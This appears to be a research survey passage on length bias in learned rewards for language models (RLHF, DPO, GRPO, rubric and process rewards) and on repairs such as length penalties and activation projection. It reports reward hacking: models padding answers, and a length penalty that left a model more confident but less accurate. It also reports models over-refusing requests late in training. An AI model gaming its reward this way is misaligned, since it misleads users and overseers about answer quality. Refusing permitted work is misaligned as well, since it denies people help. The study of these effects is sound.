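A single score for each answer keeps the reward model from paying by the token, but other parts of training can add up quantities over tokens. The simplest is a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues tested the following one:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens/100

When λ is 8, each token lowers the total reward by 0.08, so writing 100 more tokens increases the total only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 8. This penalty is a deliberate negative per-step offset.

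The usual penalty for departing from the starting model behaves similarly. It adds up, over every token in an answer, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives that token and the probability the starting model gave it. On the trained model's own answers, the expected value at each token cannot be negative, so longer answers tend to receive a larger penalty. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's strength, their average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, but answer length barely changed on the other two datasets.

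Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same sum as a reward. This method trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the following quantity as the answer's reward, where β is a constant that the designer chooses:

implicit reward = β × sum over tokens of log(new probability / starting probability)

If the logarithm averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.1, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.1 and a 200-token answer gets 0.2. Lamparth and colleagues cite an argument by Lu and colleagues (2024) that this makes DPO depend on length. They also describe experiments by Park and colleagues (2024) in which the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the training comparisons but substantially on the trained model's own answers. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit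 reward in 11 of 12 settings.

The comparison with a positive per-step offset is loose, because DPO does not run an agent that tries to maximize this sum. But a search procedure can try to maximize it. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Rafailov and colleagues (2024) searched for answers with a high implicit reward, a wide enough search produced extremely long answers.

Length can also grow because of how the algorithm averages its loss. GRPO, the group-relative method for language models that DanceGRPO adapts to pictures, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Its original form then averages the loss over the answer's tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, even if the reward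 is perfectly accurate.

*R²PO* (2026) describes this effect, citing earlier work by DeepSeek. After 100 training steps on mathematics problems, the average length of wrong answers had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while that of correct answers had stayed at 212. The sample was only 100 problems, but the pattern is what the averaging would produce. As with the offline agents that survived under any reward, the algorithm causes the effect, so replacing the reward model would not remove it.

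Some systems return to scoring parts of an answer. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that they too have a strong length bias, with the length of a step distorting its score. Other systems use a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required them to include something, but length had almost no relation to meeting the criteria that required them to leave something out. These are correlations, and the paper does not claim to show what caused the growth.

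### When longer answers are better

People sometimes want longer answers, and reward models should reflect that when they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who showed that part of the correlation between reward and length tracks real information. They also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that two ways of suppressing length lowered reward models' overall accuracy. On prompts where raters wanted the longer answer, both methods more than doubled the error rate.

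But an answer can become more complete and worse overall, because each added claim may be wrong. Lamparth and colleagues report that in the rubric experiments, judges who didn't use the rubric rated the trained model above the original only for completeness, and below it for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

Researchers can separate length from quality by changing the question they ask raters. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters judged each summary relative to its length. To compare a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, they were told to imagine that those had been the length limits and choose the summary that used its limit better. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. This works well when the user has chosen a length, but it doesn't show whether 100 or 200 tokens would have been better.

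A statistical correction is easier to apply to existing comparisons. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains that a length-controlled win rate comes from a regression that predicts which answer wins and includes a term for length. Removing that term gives an estimate of how often a model would win if length had no effect. This brings automated rankings closer to those from a large public vote, but the correction is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write answers of different lengths.

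Comparing answers within narrow length bands, as Singhal and colleagues did, requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the relationship, but it fails when training changes length so much that few answers of similar length are left to compare. Counterfactual rewriting avoids that problem but relies on artificial answers, and a padded answer may be worse than the longer answers people would naturally write. A reward model's preference for padding is still clear evidence of a fault, since padding adds little a reader could want.

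### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Even when a length correction works, training may push the language model to exploit another weakness in the reward model instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with three strengths of the per-token penalty and four runs at each. TriviaQA consists of factual questions with open-ended answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

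| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty worked as intended, and MMLU results showed no problem. But the model became more confident even as its accuracy on open-ended questions fell. After RLHF without the penalty, its accuracy and confidence were about the same as before training, so RLHF alone does not explain the change.

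Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already gets lower scores from reward models. Fein and colleagues found that reward models were 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. This could explain the higher confidence, but the increase in wrong answers is harder to explain. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether their reward model gave higher scores to these answers when they were more confident. The effect on accuracy also varied, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52% at the strongest penalty.

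The side effect may differ in another system. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of penalty that Singhal and colleagues had used. Late in training, the models' quality declined and they began refusing requests out of excessive caution, which a developer checking only for overconfidence would have missed.

Checking the repaired reward model itself can also be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues tested post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method estimates how reward changes with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the five models changed from favouring long answers to favouring short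 ones.

They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a real repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes useful information. The same repaired reward can help one starting model and harm another, because training leads them to different answers. Fluri and colleagues' proofs about learned rewards rest on the same problem, that a reward's error on the data need not match its error on what the agent does. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model on the repaired reward, or using the reward to choose among many answers, and then checking the results for at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

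### How language models compare with the other cases

The table compares the main ways length or duration can affect a learned reward. The last column shows whether the learner can make its own output or episode longer.

| Learner | Where length enters | Why the reward favours it | Can the bias favour short outputs? | Does the learner affect length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained on praise | Reward adds up over steps | People praise more than they punish | Yes, if punishment dominates and failure ends the episode | Yes |
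| Imitation learners | Reward adds up over steps | An engineer chose a positive formula | Yes, with a negative formula | Yes, unless episodes have a fixed length |
| Atari agents trained on ranked games | Reward adds up over steps | Better recordings also lasted longer | Yes, when equal-length clips leave the offset to chance | Yes, in some games |
| Robots trained on progress scores | The model reads elapsed time, and some methods add up its scores | Training labels come from the clock | Yes, if each step has a penalty | Yes, unless attempts have a fixed length |
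| Image generators | It usually doesn't | No such preference can form | No | Usually not |
| Language models trained with RLHF | The model reads the length of the finished answer | Raters often choose longer answers, and length can go with quality | Yes, after overcorrection | Yes, up to a token limit |

The idle Beam Rider player collected a small reward at every step, whereas a long-winded language model gains nothing from an extra token unless that token changes how the reward model scores the whole answer. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a finding that the relationship between reward and length flattens beyond about 100 tokens.

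Robot progress models are closer to the language-model case, because in both a neural network has learned to treat length or time as a sign of quality. But the robot's labels can be wrong about a particular moment, whereas a rater who chooses a longer answer may be right. More comparisons from the same raters would not correct their preference for length, just as they would not have stopped raters from punishing deaths in Montezuma's Revenge.

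Some remedies carry over directly from games to text. Brown and colleagues corrected their Atari rewards by adding recordings of idle play and ranking them last. Bharadwaj and colleagues did much the same with text by having a language model make rejected answers wordier, then adding pairs that ranked the originally preferred answer above the wordier one. This reduced disagreement with human judges about length by only 3.4 percentage points, while the idle recordings changed the Atari predictions dramatically. The text model has a harder distinction to learn because extra words sometimes improve an answer, whereas idling is never good play in those games.

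Language models can also be trained with per-step penalties, with the same risk that the model earns the most reward by giving up early. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on reasoning models in which a constant length penalty caused their reasoning to collapse.

Fixing the episode length works well for simulated robots, but fixing the answer length works poorly for general writing because different questions need different amounts of text. Learning a reward for the absorbing state has no obvious use when an answer receives one score at the end. Subtracting the average score from each answer's score, as GRPO does, doesn't help either, because it leaves the difference between a long answer's score and a short one's unchanged.

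Fein and colleagues' repair might be useful in the other direction. They recorded the reward model's internal activations for wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers and took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction, p, associated with length. For each new answer with activations h, they subtract the part that lies along that direction:

repaired activations = h − (p · h)p

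On a broad set of answers, the repair reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across all five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models were used to select the best of 64 answers, the repair also improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five.

Robot progress models are neural networks too, so researchers could try the same subtraction with pairs of videos that show the same progress at different elapsed times. Fein and colleagues tested only language reward models and found that sycophancy was hard to remove this way because agreement with the user was entangled with useful information. Elapsed time might be similarly hard to remove from a robot model, because it rises with progress in most successful recordings.
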